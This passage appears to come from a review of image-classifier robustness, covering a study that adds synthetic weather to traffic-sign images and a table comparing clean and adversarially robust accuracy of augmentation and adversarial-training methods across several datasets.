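Clean accuracy and corruption robustness can improve together, but they may not peak at the same settings. In the stylised-image pipeline, accuracy on corrupted images generally peaked at a higher share of repainted images than clean accuracy did. On Tiny-ImageNet, adding repainting to the synthetic images and photo operations raised accuracy on corrupted images from 45.57% to 48.00% but lowered clean accuracy from 73.72% to 73.07%. Repainting also made each pass through the training data take 2.6 to 2.7 times as long as in ordinary training.

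Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained a generative model to add realistic weather to pictures of traffic signs. They compared three ways of choosing the weather for each training image: at random, as the worst of ten random draws, or by a ten-step gradient search. The comparison of AdvMix with RandMix did not include the second option, which is a simple alternative. The table gives percentage accuracy at the highest test severity, after training at that severity.

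| Selection | Heavy snow | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Worst of ten | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Gradient search | 75.8 | 62.8 |

For rain, these gains are small, since ordinary training already reached 57.9%. Training with milder rain did better, reaching 70.2% with the gradient search and 66.1% with random selection. The gap between those two results was the only significant difference when the two methods were compared on accuracy and calibration in both snow and rain. Random selection needs far less computation, so the search is hard to justify for snow.

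Even the best network classified only about 70% of signs correctly in heavy rain, although its training had included simulated rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers, and a larger one might do better. General robustness training did worse in heavy rain. Adversarial training at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 reached 54.0% accuracy, and AugMix without its consistency penalty reached 29.7%.

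### Clean and robust accuracy side by side

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Only rows with the same source, dataset and attack can be compared directly, because networks and training recipes differ between studies. The 67.30% accuracy for added labels needs to be confirmed with a stronger attack.

| Dataset and training method | Clean | Robust | Attack and size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
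| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.6 | 8.7 | 20-step PGD, L-infinity 2/255 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 95.8 | 6.7 | 20-step PGD, L-infinity 2/255 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, CutMix | 96.0 | 7.9 | 20-step PGD, L-infinity 2/255 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, PixMix | 95.8 | 17.9 | 20-step PGD, L-infinity 2/255 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, AdversarialAugment | 93.37 | 41.13 | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, L-infinity 2/255 | Calian and colleagues |
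| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 86.08 | 78.20 | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, L-infinity 2/255 | Calian and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 96.75 | 0.73 | 20-step PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | Lamb and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.68 | 45.13 | 20-step PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | Lamb and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, Interpolated Adversarial Training with mixup | 93.55 | 45.11 | 20-step PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | Lamb and colleagues |
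| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.3 | 47.3 | Reduced AutoAttack, L-infinity 8/255 | Bunk and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, Adversarially Optimized Mixup | 79.8 | 48.7 | Reduced AutoAttack, L-infinity 8/255 | Bunk and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with crops, 70 layers | 85.29 | 57.14 | AutoAttack's gradient attacks and MultiTargeted, L-infinity 8/255 | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, the same with generated images and CutMix | 88.54 | 64.20 | AutoAttack's gradient attacks and MultiTargeted, L-infinity 8/255 | Rebuffi and colleagues |
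| ImageNet, PixMix | 77.4 | 0 | PGD, L-infinity 2/255 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 79.13 | 5.94 | 40-step PGD, L-infinity 0.03 | Amerehi and Healy |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 67.82 | 29.68 | 40-step PGD, L-infinity 0.03 | Amerehi and Healy |
| ImageNet, adversarial training with added labels | 73.30 | 67.30 | 40-step PGD, L-infinity 0.03 | Amerehi and Healy |
| Palm veins, ordinary | 85.55 | 30.45 | 10-step PGD, L-infinity 0.2/255 | Li and colleagues |
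| Palm veins, mixup | 93.90 | 4.87 | 10-step PGD, L-infinity 0.2/255 | Li and colleagues |
| CelebA smiles, ordinary | 90.22 | 18.60 | Style search, 0.03 per style number | Gowal and colleagues |
| CelebA smiles, AdvMix | 92.29 | 74.55 | Style search, 0.03 per style number | Gowal and colleagues |
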